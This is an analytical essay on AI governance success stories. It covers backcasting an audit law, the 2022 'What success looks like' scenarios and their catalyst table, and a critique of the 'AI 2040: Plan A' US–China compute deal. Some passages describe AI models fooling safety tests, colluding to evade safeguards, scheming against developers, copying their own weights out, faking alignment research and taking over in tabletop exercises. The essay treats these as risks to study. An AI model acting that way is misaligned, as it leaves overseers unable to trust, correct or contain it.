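An author who believes that independent audits of AI systems would reduce the risk might build a success story around them. The story would end in a world where nobody uses a potentially catastrophic system until independent auditors have found it safe, and this arrangement can last while people decide what to do next.

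The author nearcasts, so the story starts soon. A few companies lead, and the best American one is two months ahead of its closest Chinese rival. Auditors can measure fairly well what a system can do, but they can't reliably tell whether it is hiding its aims. The story is for members of the US Congress, so the author stipulates one decision by Congress, a law requiring an audit before any powerful system goes on sale.

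Reasoning backwards from a safe outcome seems to work well. For the world to be safe at the end, somebody must have stopped each dangerous system. To stop it, they must have known it was dangerous, so an auditor must have found the problem. The auditor needed access to the system and good enough tests, so a law must have granted the access, and somebody must have paid for the tests and trained the auditors. Reasoning backwards also shows when the work must start. If the tests take two years to develop and the first dangerous system is eighteen months away, the work should have started six months ago.

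The author then works forward through the same story. The law takes effect, and the leading company builds a system that might be dangerous. The company uses it internally to speed up its own research, as the company in *AI 2027* does, rather than selling it, so the law never requires an audit. While reasoning backwards, the author had assumed that an auditor saw every dangerous system, because the ending required it, but nothing in the law ensures this.

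The author can change the law so that it also applies before internal use. But the audit takes three months and the Chinese rival is two months behind, so the American company comes out of the audit a month behind. That gives it a strong reason to choose a lenient auditor or to describe the system as less powerful than it is. Some officials will want to waive the rule for national security. If the auditor does report a danger, the story also needs an official who has the power to keep the system switched off and a reason to do so while the rival catches up.

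Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose auditors would recognize 80% of the dangerous systems they examined. An author using only the backward chain might conclude that the original law would stop 80% of dangerous systems. But if companies keep half of these systems for internal use, auditors see only the other half and recognize 40% of the total. If officials then act on only half of the bad reports, the law stops 20%. Extending it to internal use would raise this to 40%, as long as the longer delays didn't make officials even less willing to act.

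The forward version can also be wrong. An author who assumes that everyone will keep following their present incentives may conclude that no law can work, and backcasting was meant to break that habit. Officials' incentives could change after an accident, for instance, or after a demonstration that convinced them their own side's system was out of control. The author can include such an event in the story, but should then say that the law depends on it.

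The other way to remove the pressure is for China to require the same three-month audit. Both companies would then lose three months, so the American one would keep its lead. Reasoning backwards from a safe American system would not have produced this condition, because the Chinese company isn't in that chain. Congress can't decide what China does, so the author can't just stipulate the Chinese audit and has to explain why the Chinese government would agree to it, perhaps because it too fears losing control of its systems. The author also has to explain how each side would know that the other's audits were genuine. The story is now about a treaty that includes the audits among its terms.

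## The six stories of 2022 and the factors drawn from them

The audit example followed one factor through one story in some detail. In the six stories of *What success looks like*, Hobbhahn, Räuker, Yannick Mühlhäuser, Jasper Götting and Simon Grimm covered much more ground in much less depth. They knew that the stories lacked important counterarguments, and said that each point could fill an article of its own.

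### The six stories

In the first story, alignment is much easier than expected. AI models understand human values better as they improve, and they don't develop strong tendencies to seek influence. If something does go wrong, researchers can look inside a large model to see what its parts do, and can get honest answers from it. The 2022 paper notes that simple mechanisms already make some powerful parties look after weaker ones. For example, evolution made parents care about their children, and elections keep governments roughly in line with their citizens. Perhaps something equally simple will work for AI. The paper treats this story as desirable but unlikely, because the analogies are weak and a society can survive a few market failures but perhaps not one misaligned AI.

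In the second story, many technical and governance measures work together. Within ten years of the first TAI, several international companies have deployed powerful systems, and well-designed incentives lead all of them to put alignment first. They test their models extensively, employ teams to look for dangerous behaviour, and have off switches and emergency plans ready. A model sometimes fools several tests, but never all of them. The paper describes this story as more plausible than the first but gives many ways it could fail. The safeguards might not keep up with more intelligent systems, several AIs might cooperate to get around them, or someone might deliberately use an AI to cause harm.

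In the third story, AI is everywhere by 2040 and the public isn't worried about it. Then a finance firm's system exploits a loophole, amasses extraordinary wealth and causes an unprecedented stock market crash, and hundreds of millions of people lose their jobs in the recession that follows. AI safety advocates use the public outcry to get strict rules passed. Companies need intensive vetting before they can use AI above a certain capability level, and they can't use advanced AI for financial trading or weapons at all. The rules slow AI down, and money and talent flow into alignment research. The authors modelled this on nuclear power, which countries regulate heavily and use less than they might have because of several accidents. They think the story is somewhat unlikely, though more likely than the first two, because they doubt governments would jointly and effectively regulate such a useful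 and broad technology. One reader also doubted that an accident would lead to the right kind of regulation.

In the fourth story, alignment happens by luck. Safety research has produced no breakthroughs by the time somebody builds TAI, but the first system infers its operators' intentions fairly accurately and mostly considers plans they would endorse. The AI safety community persuades the operators to use it to work out how to align later systems. Most developers adopt the resulting methods voluntarily because they add very little burden, and governments and industry help to enforce them. "What success looks like" calls this story unlikely, because people would have to be lucky and then prevent every deployment of an unaligned TAI.

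The fifth story is about cooperation led by the United States and China. During the 2020s, lethal AI failures and frightening autonomous weapons make people in both countries more aware of the danger, and most computer scientists come to accept that the alignment problem exists. A few great powers agree to prevent hasty or secret development of potentially transformative AI, even at significant cost. They restrict development, set up auditing and monitoring like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and keep these measures in place until international projects have built robustly aligned advanced AI. According to the paper, this works only if all the relevant powers are highly willing to cooperate and can keep everyone else in check.

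The last story is an Apollo project for AI. TAI needs more computing power than private companies can afford, so governments take over the largest programmes. One of them gets far enough ahead to feel comfortable spending a lot on safety. The intended bargain seems to be that other countries get access to the best AI technology if they stop developing their own TAI and accept a political compromise. Countries that refuse face heavy economic costs. The leader doesn't need to have TAI yet, as long as everyone agrees that it is clearly ahead. The authors think such a lead is somewhat unlikely and would be hard to judge accurately, and that the leader might not use it well.

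None of the six stories is presented as likely, and they come with no probabilities. The stories also overlap, since lethal AI failures help start the cooperation in the fifth story much as a crash brings about regulation in the third. One reader's "median-optimistic" future was a mixture that included part of the first story, along with wars that kill millions or tens of millions of people.

### From stories to catalysts

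Hobbhahn and colleagues then listed the catalysts that stood out for each story:

| Story | Catalysts |
|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | fast progress in technical solutions |
| Many measures combine | red teams, auditing firms, benchmarks, fire alarms, bounties, contingency plans, transparency rules, protection for whistleblowers, security clearances, norms among AI developers |
| Accident and regulation | lobbying, publicity, field-building, auditing firms, red teams, benchmarks |
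| Alignment by luck | international treaties, domestic laws, differential technological development |
| US–China cooperation | international treaties, monitoring and control of computing power, international diplomacy |
| Apollo project | international diplomacy, security clearances, red teams, domestic laws |

They explain most of these in three groups. The governance group is by far the largest, with fifteen measures. Besides laws and treaties, it includes bounties for outsiders who find safety problems, and differential technological development, in which governments favour the approaches to AI that are easiest to align. The technical group has five: red teams, benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), forecasting, information security and fire alarms. A fire alarm is a warning that goes off when an AI system crosses a threshold set in advance, for example by suddenly buying lots of resources.

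The societal group consists of norms among AI developers, field-building (getting more people to study AI safety), and two nearly opposite kinds of publicity. In one, the general public has a roughly informed debate about AI and puts pressure on politicians. In the other, AI remains a subject for experts and lawmakers, like financial regulation, and doesn't become a partisan issue. The paper raises problems with both. Disinformation can drive public debate, as it did with nuclear power, and a subject left to experts can get too little attention, as pandemic preparation did before covid. The table lists "publicity" in the row for the accident story without specifying which kind, but it's presumably the first, since that story depends on a public outcry.

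The explanations are more useful than the table, because they usually describe how a measure would help and often what could go wrong with it.

Auditing firms would check whether companies and governments follow agreed safety standards. This idea is modeled on financial auditing, where governments tend to defer to standards set by the accounting industry. Private auditors might keep up with AI better than a state agency, but they might also have conflicts of interest, as financial auditors do. They are not presented as clearly better than public auditors.

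Monitoring computing power could work because training a TAI would probably take a very large concentration of it. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and large computations use so much energy that they are hard to hide. The authors would ideally like an international organisation to do the monitoring. They qualify the argument with "if current trends continue" and "at least for now", which matters because inspectors would have much less to look for if developers learned to train dangerous systems with far fewer chips.

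The case for protecting whistleblowers is that complicated safety rules are hard to enforce. Tax authorities have the same problem and rely partly on insiders. A law could protect employees from liability when they break a contract to report a violation, and reward them for important reports that turn out to be genuine. The paper mentions no drawback, but one obvious limit is that employees can only report problems that somebody inside the company has noticed.

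Red teams look for the ways an AI system could fail before it fails in public. They might work for the developer or for an independent firm. They could test the system in extreme situations, or investigate what it really believes using interpretability tools, which show what is happening inside a model. They should do this in a secure setting, "if that is possible". The qualification matters because a red team that provokes a very capable system into dangerous behaviour needs to be able to contain it.

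Treaties are meant to fix two weaknesses of domestic laws. Countries may relax their safety standards to help their companies compete, and a misaligned AI built in one country can harm people in all the others. The precedents cited include the Non-Proliferation Treaty for nuclear weapons and the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries gather information about one another's capabilities. However, an international AI agency could end up underfunded, understaffed and without the power to enforce anything.

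### Counting the table

The table has 27 entries and 19 different catalysts. Red teams appear in three of the six stories, more than any other catalyst. Benchmarks, auditing firms, treaties, domestic laws, diplomacy and security clearances appear in two each, and the other twelve catalysts appear once. The authors didn't present these counts as a ranking, or claim that red teams are the safest investment because they help in the most futures. When a reader asked whether they had listed the catalysts within each group in order of importance, they replied that the order was random.

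The counts also depend heavily on the story about combining many measures, which supplies ten of the 27 entries. Without it, red teams would appear twice, as often as treaties, domestic laws and diplomacy.

Some rows don't match their stories either. The US–China story includes "exhaustive institutionalized auditing", but auditing isn't in its row. The Apollo row includes red teams, which aren't in its story. If both rows matched their stories, auditing would appear three times and red teams twice. The accident story is mostly about new regulation, yet its row has no laws, treaties or safety regulations.

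Six of the measures explained in the paper appear in no row of the table: bans, safety regulations, sharing the risks and benefits of AI between countries, information sharing, forecasting and information security. Two others, lobbying and fast technical progress, are in the table but have no explanation. Fast technical progress is hardly a measure anyone could take, because in its story the technical problem turns out to be easy.

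The absence of information security is the most surprising. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025) asked what AI companies should do if AI could replace their top researchers by 2027. He named two minimum requirements, without which he expected catastrophe by default. The first AI to speed up alignment research significantly must not be successfully scheming, which means secretly working against its developers. The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, must also be secure. If someone steals them, or the model copies itself to outside computers, nobody can be sure that the developer's safety measures are still in use.

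Hobbhahn was writing alone in 2025, about a more urgent situation, so this doesn't prove that the 2022 table was mistaken. But security matters in nearly all six stories. A thief could wipe out the Apollo project's lead, for example, or run a stolen system without any of the safeguards in the second story. Security may be missing from the table because a shared need is easy to overlook when looking for what stands out in each story.

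### Scenario variables

How much a catalyst helps depends on the world in which people try it. The authors therefore list ten scenario variables separately:

- how willing countries and companies are to cooperate
- when TAI arrives
- takeoff speed
- the alignment tax
- what type of actors develop TAI
- how many of them there are
- how unequal their power is
- what kind of technical solution makes AI safe
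- how important people think AI is
- how well known AI safety is

The alignment tax is the extra cost, in money, time or performance, of building an aligned TAI instead of an unaligned one. Suppose a company cares mostly about profit and would accept a 5% rise in costs to make its system safe. It would pay for alignment that adds 3% without any law, but it probably wouldn't pay for alignment that adds 40% unless a law forced its competitors to do the same. The tax could be negative if aligned systems also worked better. In the story of alignment by luck, the tax is very small, so the domestic laws in that row only have to deal with the few developers who don't align their systems voluntarily.

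Takeoff speed is how fast AI improves after transformative AI arrives. People often measure it by the time until superintelligence, meaning AI that clearly outperforms humans at nearly every task. A fast takeoff might last a year or less. A treaty that takes three years to negotiate would then come too late unless governments had started early, but a contingency plan written in advance could still be useful.

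The number of actors can mean how many can build TAI, have built it, or have deployed it. The authors expect cooperation to be harder among a hundred actors than among five or fewer. Five developers form 10 pairs in which distrust could arise, and a hundred form 4,950.

Catalysts are things people could bring about. Variables describe the situation people are in, and one value of a variable may be no better than another. For example, it isn't obviously better for a company to build TAI than for a government to do so. But companies mostly want profit, while governments care more about international power, so a measure that restrains one may do little to restrain the other.

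Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, said in a comment that he was working out further variables. His later literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, similarly distinguishes "strategic parameters", the features of the world that determine which interventions are appropriate, from the levers that particular actors can use.

The boundary between catalysts and variables isn't sharp, because many catalysts work by changing a variable. Diplomacy, for example, is a catalyst meant to increase the level of cooperation, which is a variable. Similarly, field-building makes AI safety better known. However, signing an agreement can't lower the alignment tax. Researchers might lower it, but only as far as the technical problem allows.

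Changing the variables can also reverse a recommendation. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares three strategies under different assumptions about how hard alignment is and how soon TAI arrives. If alignment is very hard and TAI is coming soon, it favours a global moratorium. If there is plenty of time, it favours regulated development with international cooperation, which keeps the benefits of AI and leaves other options open. These recommendations are based on judgment rather than measurement, but they illustrate why we can't learn much about how useful a treaty would be by counting the stories that mention one. The paper also argues that the variables tend to move together, since a later TAI generally means a slower takeoff. Some combinations of the ten variables are therefore much more likely than others.

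### What the table leaves out

The table doesn't show how large each factor's effect is. Monitoring of computing power appears in one row and red teams in three, but the US–China agreement might collapse without monitoring, because neither side could tell whether the other was complying. The Apollo project, by contrast, might go almost as well with no red teams as with good ones, if its alignment researchers were already finding the same problems.

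It also doesn't include what would happen if nobody worked on the catalyst. Companies might hire red teams anyway because failures embarrass them, in which case a campaign for red teams would add little. If alignment is as easy as in the first story, most of the measures in the other rows would hardly affect the outcome.

The burden of each measure is missing too, although some measures are far more burdensome than others. A legislature could pass a whistleblower law in a single session, while the restrictions in the accident story severely slow the development and use of AI. In his 2025 plan, Hobbhahn suggested that somebody set a safety budget and estimate how much each feasible action would reduce the risk, compared with doing nothing. He expected this to be hard but thought even rough guesses would be informative.

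The table also doesn't show how the catalysts interact. Suppose benchmarks miss 20% of dangerous models and red teams also miss 20%. If the misses are independent, only 4% of dangerous models get past both, but if both methods miss the same models, 20% do, and the second method adds nothing. The table would look the same in either case. Hobbhahn also raised this problem in 2025, saying that a better plan would choose measures whose failures are uncorrelated, or that cover for each other's weaknesses.

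Other catalysts may conflict with each other. The story about combining many measures includes both transparency rules, which would make companies report their accidents, and security clearances, which would limit who can see sensitive information. A detailed accident report could easily contain such information. Bounties are also limited, because outsiders can't find many safety gaps without access to a system's code and design.

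A catalyst from one story can even remove a step that another story needs. The paper's example of a fire alarm goes off when an AI shows suspicious trading patterns. In the accident story, an alarm like that might have stopped the finance firm's system before the crash. Hundreds of millions of people would have kept their jobs, but the outcry that led to the regulation would never have happened. Fire alarms would clearly still be worth having, but anyone who installs them would need another way to get regulation.

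### The story the authors left out

A reader suggested a seventh story, in which one actor performs a "pivotal act" before anybody has AGI. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* defines a pivotal act as a single act that changes the world enough to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. In discussions of AI risk, this usually means that the first group with a sufficiently powerful technology forcibly stops everyone else from building dangerous AI.

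Hobbhahn and colleagues replied that they had considered such a story and decided against it. They thought it might give the effective altruism community, which included many of their readers, a bad reputation, even though some people had already discussed the idea in public. The reader accepted that they might not want to discuss the frightening versions, but thought it "tragic" that people so rarely discussed other kinds of pivotal acts and processes, which needn't be frightening.

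There are better reasons to be wary of a pivotal act than how it sounds. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* supports a large change in humanity's course but objects to getting all of it from one act by one agent. An institution's willingness to carry out such an act is itself harmful, and that harm might outweigh the benefit or prevent the act. The 2022 post could have included the story with a poor verdict on these grounds, as it did with others.

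Leaving out a story about one dominant actor probably changed the list of catalysts. In such a story, the author has to explain how that actor stops others from stealing its technology, so information security would very likely have had its own entry. The author also has to explain what prevents the actor from abusing its power, which calls for checks on whoever controls the technology. None of the 19 catalysts is mainly about such checks. The story would also have made some existing catalysts look worse. For example, sharing knowledge widely helps countries cooperate but makes it harder for a single actor to stay ahead.

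The Apollo story comes closest of the six, but its leader relies on bargaining and economic pressure. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* openly discusses a closer match, Strategic Advantage. In this strategy, the United States or a group of allies takes control of the AI companies, races to build aligned TAI, and uses its dominant position to keep rivals and rogue actors from gaining a foothold. The paper rates this as the most dangerous of its three strategies, because the outcome could be catastrophic if the central project were compromised or misaligned. It also warns that a country that adopted this strategy would find it very hard to switch to cooperation later, because the race would have damaged the trust that cooperation needs.

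## AI 2040: Plan A, a success story told year by year

Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026. It is 90 pages long, by the count in Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, and has more than a dozen supplements on subjects such as verification and economics. Each of the six stories from 2022, by contrast, covers the whole transition in a few paragraphs, with hardly any dates. In *Plan A*, a follow-up post suggesting further work, AI Futures Project claims that nobody has publicly worked out a rival plan in nearly as much depth.

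The story begins in a world much like the one in *AI 2027*, where superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody acted. The United States then makes only good choices. Everyone else behaves as they naturally would, and tries to thwart the United States whenever that would benefit them, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote some of the scenario's text. *AI 2040* is advice to the US government, so it can assume that government's decisions but has to explain China's.

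### From the first incidents to superintelligence

In the late 2020s, a series of alarming AI incidents convinces the US government that it is losing control of events. Officials want to slow AI development, but analysts keep warning that China would continue and gain a dangerous advantage. The president therefore proposes that the two countries regulate AI together. China agrees, partly because it shares some of the worries and partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced agreement that keeps the two countries level.

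The two governments don't trust each other, so each needs to be safe even if the other cheats as hard as it can. They start with the chips that AI systems run on. Like the 2022 story, this approach relies on the small number of chipmakers and the difficulty of hiding large data centres. The governments order the chipmakers to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to check. Inspectors trace most of the chips outside the large data centres through the manufacturers' sales records. "AI 2040: Plan A" estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. The chips then go to data centres where each side can monitor what the other is doing.

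AI development stops for about six months in 2029 while the inspectors set up their equipment, and resumes in January 2030. From then on, four principles govern the deal, which Kokotajlo set out in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in late July 2026:

1. Nobody may start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and make progress extremely fast.
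2. Companies publish how they train their systems and what happens in their research data centres. The authors call this total research transparency.
3. Companies in many countries get the chance to catch up, so that no single group controls the most capable AI.
4. If the deal collapses, the world should return to roughly where it was before, which means destroying the data centres built since.

Private companies still train the systems and sell access to them. The two governments set a limit on how capable the systems may be, and raise it at the same time and rate. Other countries agree to follow the rules in exchange for a share of the benefits.

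In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts. AI 2040 argues for this level because people could keep such systems securely contained and monitored even if some were misaligned, which wouldn't work with superintelligence. The systems are still capable enough to transform the economy. Output grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. A dividend from the new wealth supports everyone else.

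Vast numbers of these expert-level systems work on alignment. The first task is to make them trustworthy enough that they won't fake the research. They can then put tens of billions of researcher-years into the rest of the problem, perhaps replacing today's methods with a kind of AI that researchers can prove things about. Around 2040, when people are very sure the systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over a few matters, such as whether anyone can launch nuclear weapons. Humans still run everyday policy.

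Superintelligence follows in the same year. Astral Codex Ten says this quick ending is only there to keep the story moving, and that if the aligned systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure of the next step, people should wait. The year in the title therefore matters less than the handover because, according to AI 2040, waiting becomes much safer once aligned systems can prevent wars and coups.

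### Why more delay isn't always safer

A short success story can have governments pause AI until researchers have solved alignment, without specifying how long that takes. Plan A is told year by year, so it has to address how long the pause could last, and it gives several reasons to end it within a decade or two.

One is the 1.5% of chips that nobody finds. Suppose China has hidden them all and is using them to build a dangerous military AI in secret. "AI 2040: Plan A" calculates that this project would take somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave China a decisive advantage. An intelligence explosion was only a year or so away when the deal began, but the secret project has very little computing power. The AI Futures Project estimates that with a tenth of the computing power for research, an intelligence explosion takes six times as long, with an 80% range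 of 3.5 to 8 times. With a hundredth of the computing power, it would then take 6 × 6 = 36 times as long, so what would have taken a year would take 36 years, or about 12 at the low end of the range. Stealing algorithms from the legal projects would shorten this.

A reader of the same post quoted a more precise estimate of how much China could hide. If it started a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The deadline therefore already assumes that China cheats about as well as *AI 2040* estimates it could. But China has about 8% of the world's AI computing power before the deal, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, so hiding 1.4% of the world total would mean hiding the equivalent of about a sixth of its own stock. Being able to find 98.5% of the world's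 chips therefore doesn't support Astral Codex Ten's claim that the United States could be confident of seeing 98.5% of China's.

Treaties also tend to break down. START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades between them, but tensions over Ukraine led to New START's suspension in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Two examples don't show how long an AI treaty would last, and Plan A recommends a more serious study of how often such agreements fail. But if the deal had even a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 36% chance of lasting twenty.

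The third deadline comes from continuing improvements in chips and algorithms. A system that takes a city-sized data centre to train today might one day need only a university department's computers, and inspectors would then be unable to find every dangerous project. This is still a long way off. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports an estimate that training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Slowing the trend further might require governments to restrict much more than AI.

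Astral Codex Ten notes, though the main text does not, that other dangers AI might reduce, such as nuclear war, continue during a pause. Another year of delay is worthwhile only if that year's research lowers the risk from AI by more than the wait adds from everything else. This is probably easy early in the pause, but it gets harder as research progress slows and the hidden project gets closer to finishing.

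Readers couldn't have worked out these deadlines from the 2022 table, because it listed treaties as a catalyst but not how long they had to last. The detail also changes what looks useful now. For example, smuggled chips could prevent a deal that both governments wanted, because if China doesn't know where those chips are, it can't prove to the United States that it isn't using them in a secret project. Kokotajlo concludes that it matters more for China to know where its chips are than for the United States to know. He would either enforce the American restrictions on chip exports properly or repeal them, since badly enforced restrictions encourage smuggling.

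### If the deal collapses

"AI 2040: Plan A" also considers what would happen if the deal failed, and acknowledges that the plan could make this worse, because companies keep building data centres while the deal is in force. If they were a year away from superintelligence in 2029, the extra computing power might put them only a month away by 2033. A new race would leave even less time to notice that a system was misaligned.

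AI 2040 proposes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country gets the means to destroy the other's new data centres. One way is to design chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. A cruder way is for the United States to build its new data centres in Mongolia and China to build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them without firing missiles at American or Chinese soil. Kokotajlo suggests doing both, since some people distrust the technical method and others think no country would build its data centres abroad.

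In Forethought's critique, Tom Davidson compares the new data centres to dry tinder stacked up inside a city to help people manage an approaching fire. He estimates that the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He takes Plan A to imply that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion would then be 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. One that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

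Whether this is a reason to reject the plan depends on how dangerous the world would be without it. In Davidson's first case, an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, so making it faster could hardly add to the risk. In his second, a shortage of computing power would have prevented any explosion and the risk of extinction was 10%, so building the data centres could create the danger the deal was supposed to prevent. Kokotajlo thinks a collapse of the deal would leave the world no worse off than if the deal had never existed, since people would have learned more about AI in the meantime, but he would be wrong in Davidson's second case.

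Davidson also doubts that either country would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, the United States doesn't attack Russia because Russia would attack it back. If data centres work the same way, China won't destroy the American ones after the United States cheats, because the United States would then destroy China's. So the cheating would go unpunished. To stop the cheat from rebuilding, the other side would also have to destroy the chip factories and the robots that could build new ones, and by then these would be most of the economy. If a government took a few days to decide, the explosion might already be over.

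He suggests pausing the construction of chips and data centres instead, and letting AI improve slowly through better software. That would leave less computing power available for a sudden race. AI 2040 gives two reasons for preferring the opposite. Better software, unlike a data centre, leaks to secret projects. Extra computing power also makes it easier to adopt safety measures that use a lot of it. For instance, a system that writes out its reasoning in readable language might need ten times as much computing power as one that doesn't, and companies whose supply is growing fast could make up the difference within a year or two.

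Davidson leans towards starting with software, because governments could add data centres later if needed but would find it very hard to destroy existing ones. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he was sympathetic to this kind of proposal. The AI Futures Project now lists a version of Plan A that limits computing power as worth writing up, and thinks it might be easier to enforce. This suggests that the basic strategy of slowing AI under a verified deal is better supported than Plan A's choice of what to slow.

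### What the story derives and what it stipulates

Readers have found it hard to tell which parts of Plan A are advice and which are predictions. Kokotajlo accepts this criticism. The authors wrote a supplement on their assumptions, and his rule is that the main recommendations are advice and everything else is a prediction of what would happen if people followed them. He admits that there are many grey areas. In the story, foreigners get a smaller dividend than Americans because the authors think this is realistic, though in the long run they would like everyone to get the same.

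| Part of the story | Basis |
|---|---|
| The United States proposes the deal | Stipulated |
| Companies publish their research methods | Recommended, though Kokotajlo thinks it perhaps the least likely part |
| China accepts the deal | Argued from China's interests |
| Inspectors find 98.5% of chips | Estimated in a supplement |
| The deal's members make wise decisions together | Unclear |
| Researchers solve alignment by about 2040 | Judged probable if people carry out the plan really well |

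The row marked "unclear" comes from the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, which uses an episode from the scenario's year 2031. A Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning after release. This would be very valuable, but regulators rely on studying a system before anyone uses it, and a system that kept changing could invalidate their tests. Chinese regulators are happy to allow it, but American regulators aren't. The US president phones Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and both countries end up banning it.

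The critic objects that this is not much of an agreement. Treaties usually set out a procedure for settling disputes, as the World Trade Organization's rules do, so that the stronger party doesn't simply get its way. Plan A gives plenty of detail about destroying data centres but almost none about what two governments should do before destroying any. Each government would be putting much of its economy within its main rival's reach, and would probably want to know the procedure first. The critic also can't tell whether Plan A presents good choices by countries bargaining in this way as a prediction or only as a hope.

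One author replied that the group had debated how much structure to include. They decided that transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise their way through each dispute, and they would welcome a better procedure. This is a reasonable argument that the deal is better than nothing, but it doesn't explain why the bargaining in the story keeps ending in the safer choice. Much of the later success depends on that pattern.

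China's consent is better supported, but China has the most reason to sign when it is clearly losing, which is when the United States has the least. Kokotajlo thinks the United States is probably the less likely of the two to want a deal, because a country in the lead tends to think things are fine. The critic pointed out that China leads in robots, batteries and electricity, and may not expect to lose. The author replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to agree. That is true, but both countries have to want the deal at the same time, and in the story they do because "AI 2040: Plan A" stipulates that the United States wants it.

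The group has run about a hundred tabletop exercises. Most started from something like *AI 2027*, and these usually ended with superintelligence and an AI system that could take over if it was misaligned. About ten started after the United States and China had informally agreed to something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. But the exercises can't show how likely such an agreement is, because the organisers assumed it, and the outcomes depend on what the players think would happen.

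The failures may be more informative. In roughly two games, governments restricted computing power without requiring companies to publish their research. Few people could study the systems, so alignment research made little progress in several years. A new US administration then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned systems took over. In another game, researchers aligned the AI, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi. The assumption that a country makes only good choices rules out both outcomes, so it covers several elections as well as the original decision to make a deal.

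Kokotajlo's estimates show how much the stipulations matter. AI 2040 puts the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5–20%, though according to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about how likely policymakers are to adopt it. If they do, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%. Together, these figures give a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. He thinks the most likely failure after adoption is that regulators approve a dangerous system they mistakenly think is safe, which could happen at any time but is most likely early on, before they have had much practice.

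### Would governments behave like this?

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the scenario assumes that political leaders will come to see AI as the AI Futures Project does. In the story, the president treats AI regulation and the race with China as one problem. The reader argued that most politicians treat them as separate problems, and that they still give their attention to other conflicts even though China is an important rival.

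Kokotajlo gave a partial answer when 80,000 Hours asked him about a similar critique by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. He agreed that the scenario was too focused on what people in Washington think, especially the belief that the United States can't regulate AI until China does. Many Americans already want strict rules whatever other countries do. If he rewrote the scenario, he would have the United States regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. Going first would show China that the United States was serious and bring some of the benefits sooner, in case negotiations took too long.

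Kokotajlo thinks China would catch up only a little, because Chinese companies copy so much from American ones that slowing the Americans would slow both. As a first step, he suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, which he guesses now take about half. He thinks this might slow progress by 25–50%, though he stressed that he was thinking aloud. The revision improves the story because the first step no longer needs a foreign government's consent, but it still needs an American government that wants to slow its own companies.

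Leaders might go that far, he suggests, because governments can reverse themselves quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union seemed very unlikely allies until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. In the tabletop exercises, players acting as the American and Chinese governments quite often agree to shut down AI, but usually only after a dangerous system has escaped. These results suggest that a deal is possible, but that governments may not be afraid enough to make one until it is too late.

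The same reader of the announcement asked why the US government never takes over the AI companies. They thought the law would allow it and that a country that once banned alcohol is capable of drastic measures. They argued that if leaders believe superintelligence is coming and is extremely dangerous, they won't leave it in private hands, and if they don't believe it, they have no reason to make a deal with China.

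Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, made almost the opposite complaint, that Plan A amounts to nationalisation. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the plan doesn't propose to nationalise anything. It argues that the president can already use emergency powers against a company or stop it from releasing a model abroad, and that with more transparency the public could see whether such an order was justified. A reader thought this was disingenuous, because using those powers now is very damaging politically for a president and might fail in court.

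The reply deals with what Plan A recommends, but the first reader had asked what a frightened government would do. Plan A can rule out a takeover in the United States by stipulating that the country chooses well. If Plan A is right that concentrated power is one of the greatest dangers, it should probably also show what would stop a president who is tempted to take over. Kokotajlo has suggested giving Congress or the courts oversight of the president's decisions about AI, but said that this needed more research.

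Krier also worried that the inspections would catch countries that broke the deal but not governments that used the new powers against their own people. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the scenario caps AI services that guarantee not to store what customers write at the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Services without that guarantee may use the equivalent of up to 100 billion, a million times as many. If most work and politics involve asking an AI for advice, governments could read a great deal. An author replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and that surveillance would be even worse in a race. The plan could therefore easily be rewritten to allow more privacy, but the critic's point was that governments have no incentive to keep privacy promises.

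### If AI progress stalls, or can't be held back

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked what the downsides of Plan A would be if AI turned out to be a more ordinary technology that spreads slowly. In the discussion below the reply to Krier, one co-author conceded that the plan's policies only make sense if AI can become far more intelligent than people and can cause explosive growth before it does. Many economists expect growth to stay near 3% a year. Krier thinks Plan A moves too quickly from systems that can do a task to reliable, legal robots that have replaced nearly all workers.

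Some parts of the plan would still make sense if growth were slower. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected responses in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks its economic forecasts are too optimistic but that the plan would work even with much smaller economic effects. An inspection regime would make sense for any AI that could be catastrophic, even if it didn't double the economy every year. But the dividend would be far smaller, and it seems harder to believe that voters and companies would accept the restrictions if they weren't getting rich in the meantime.

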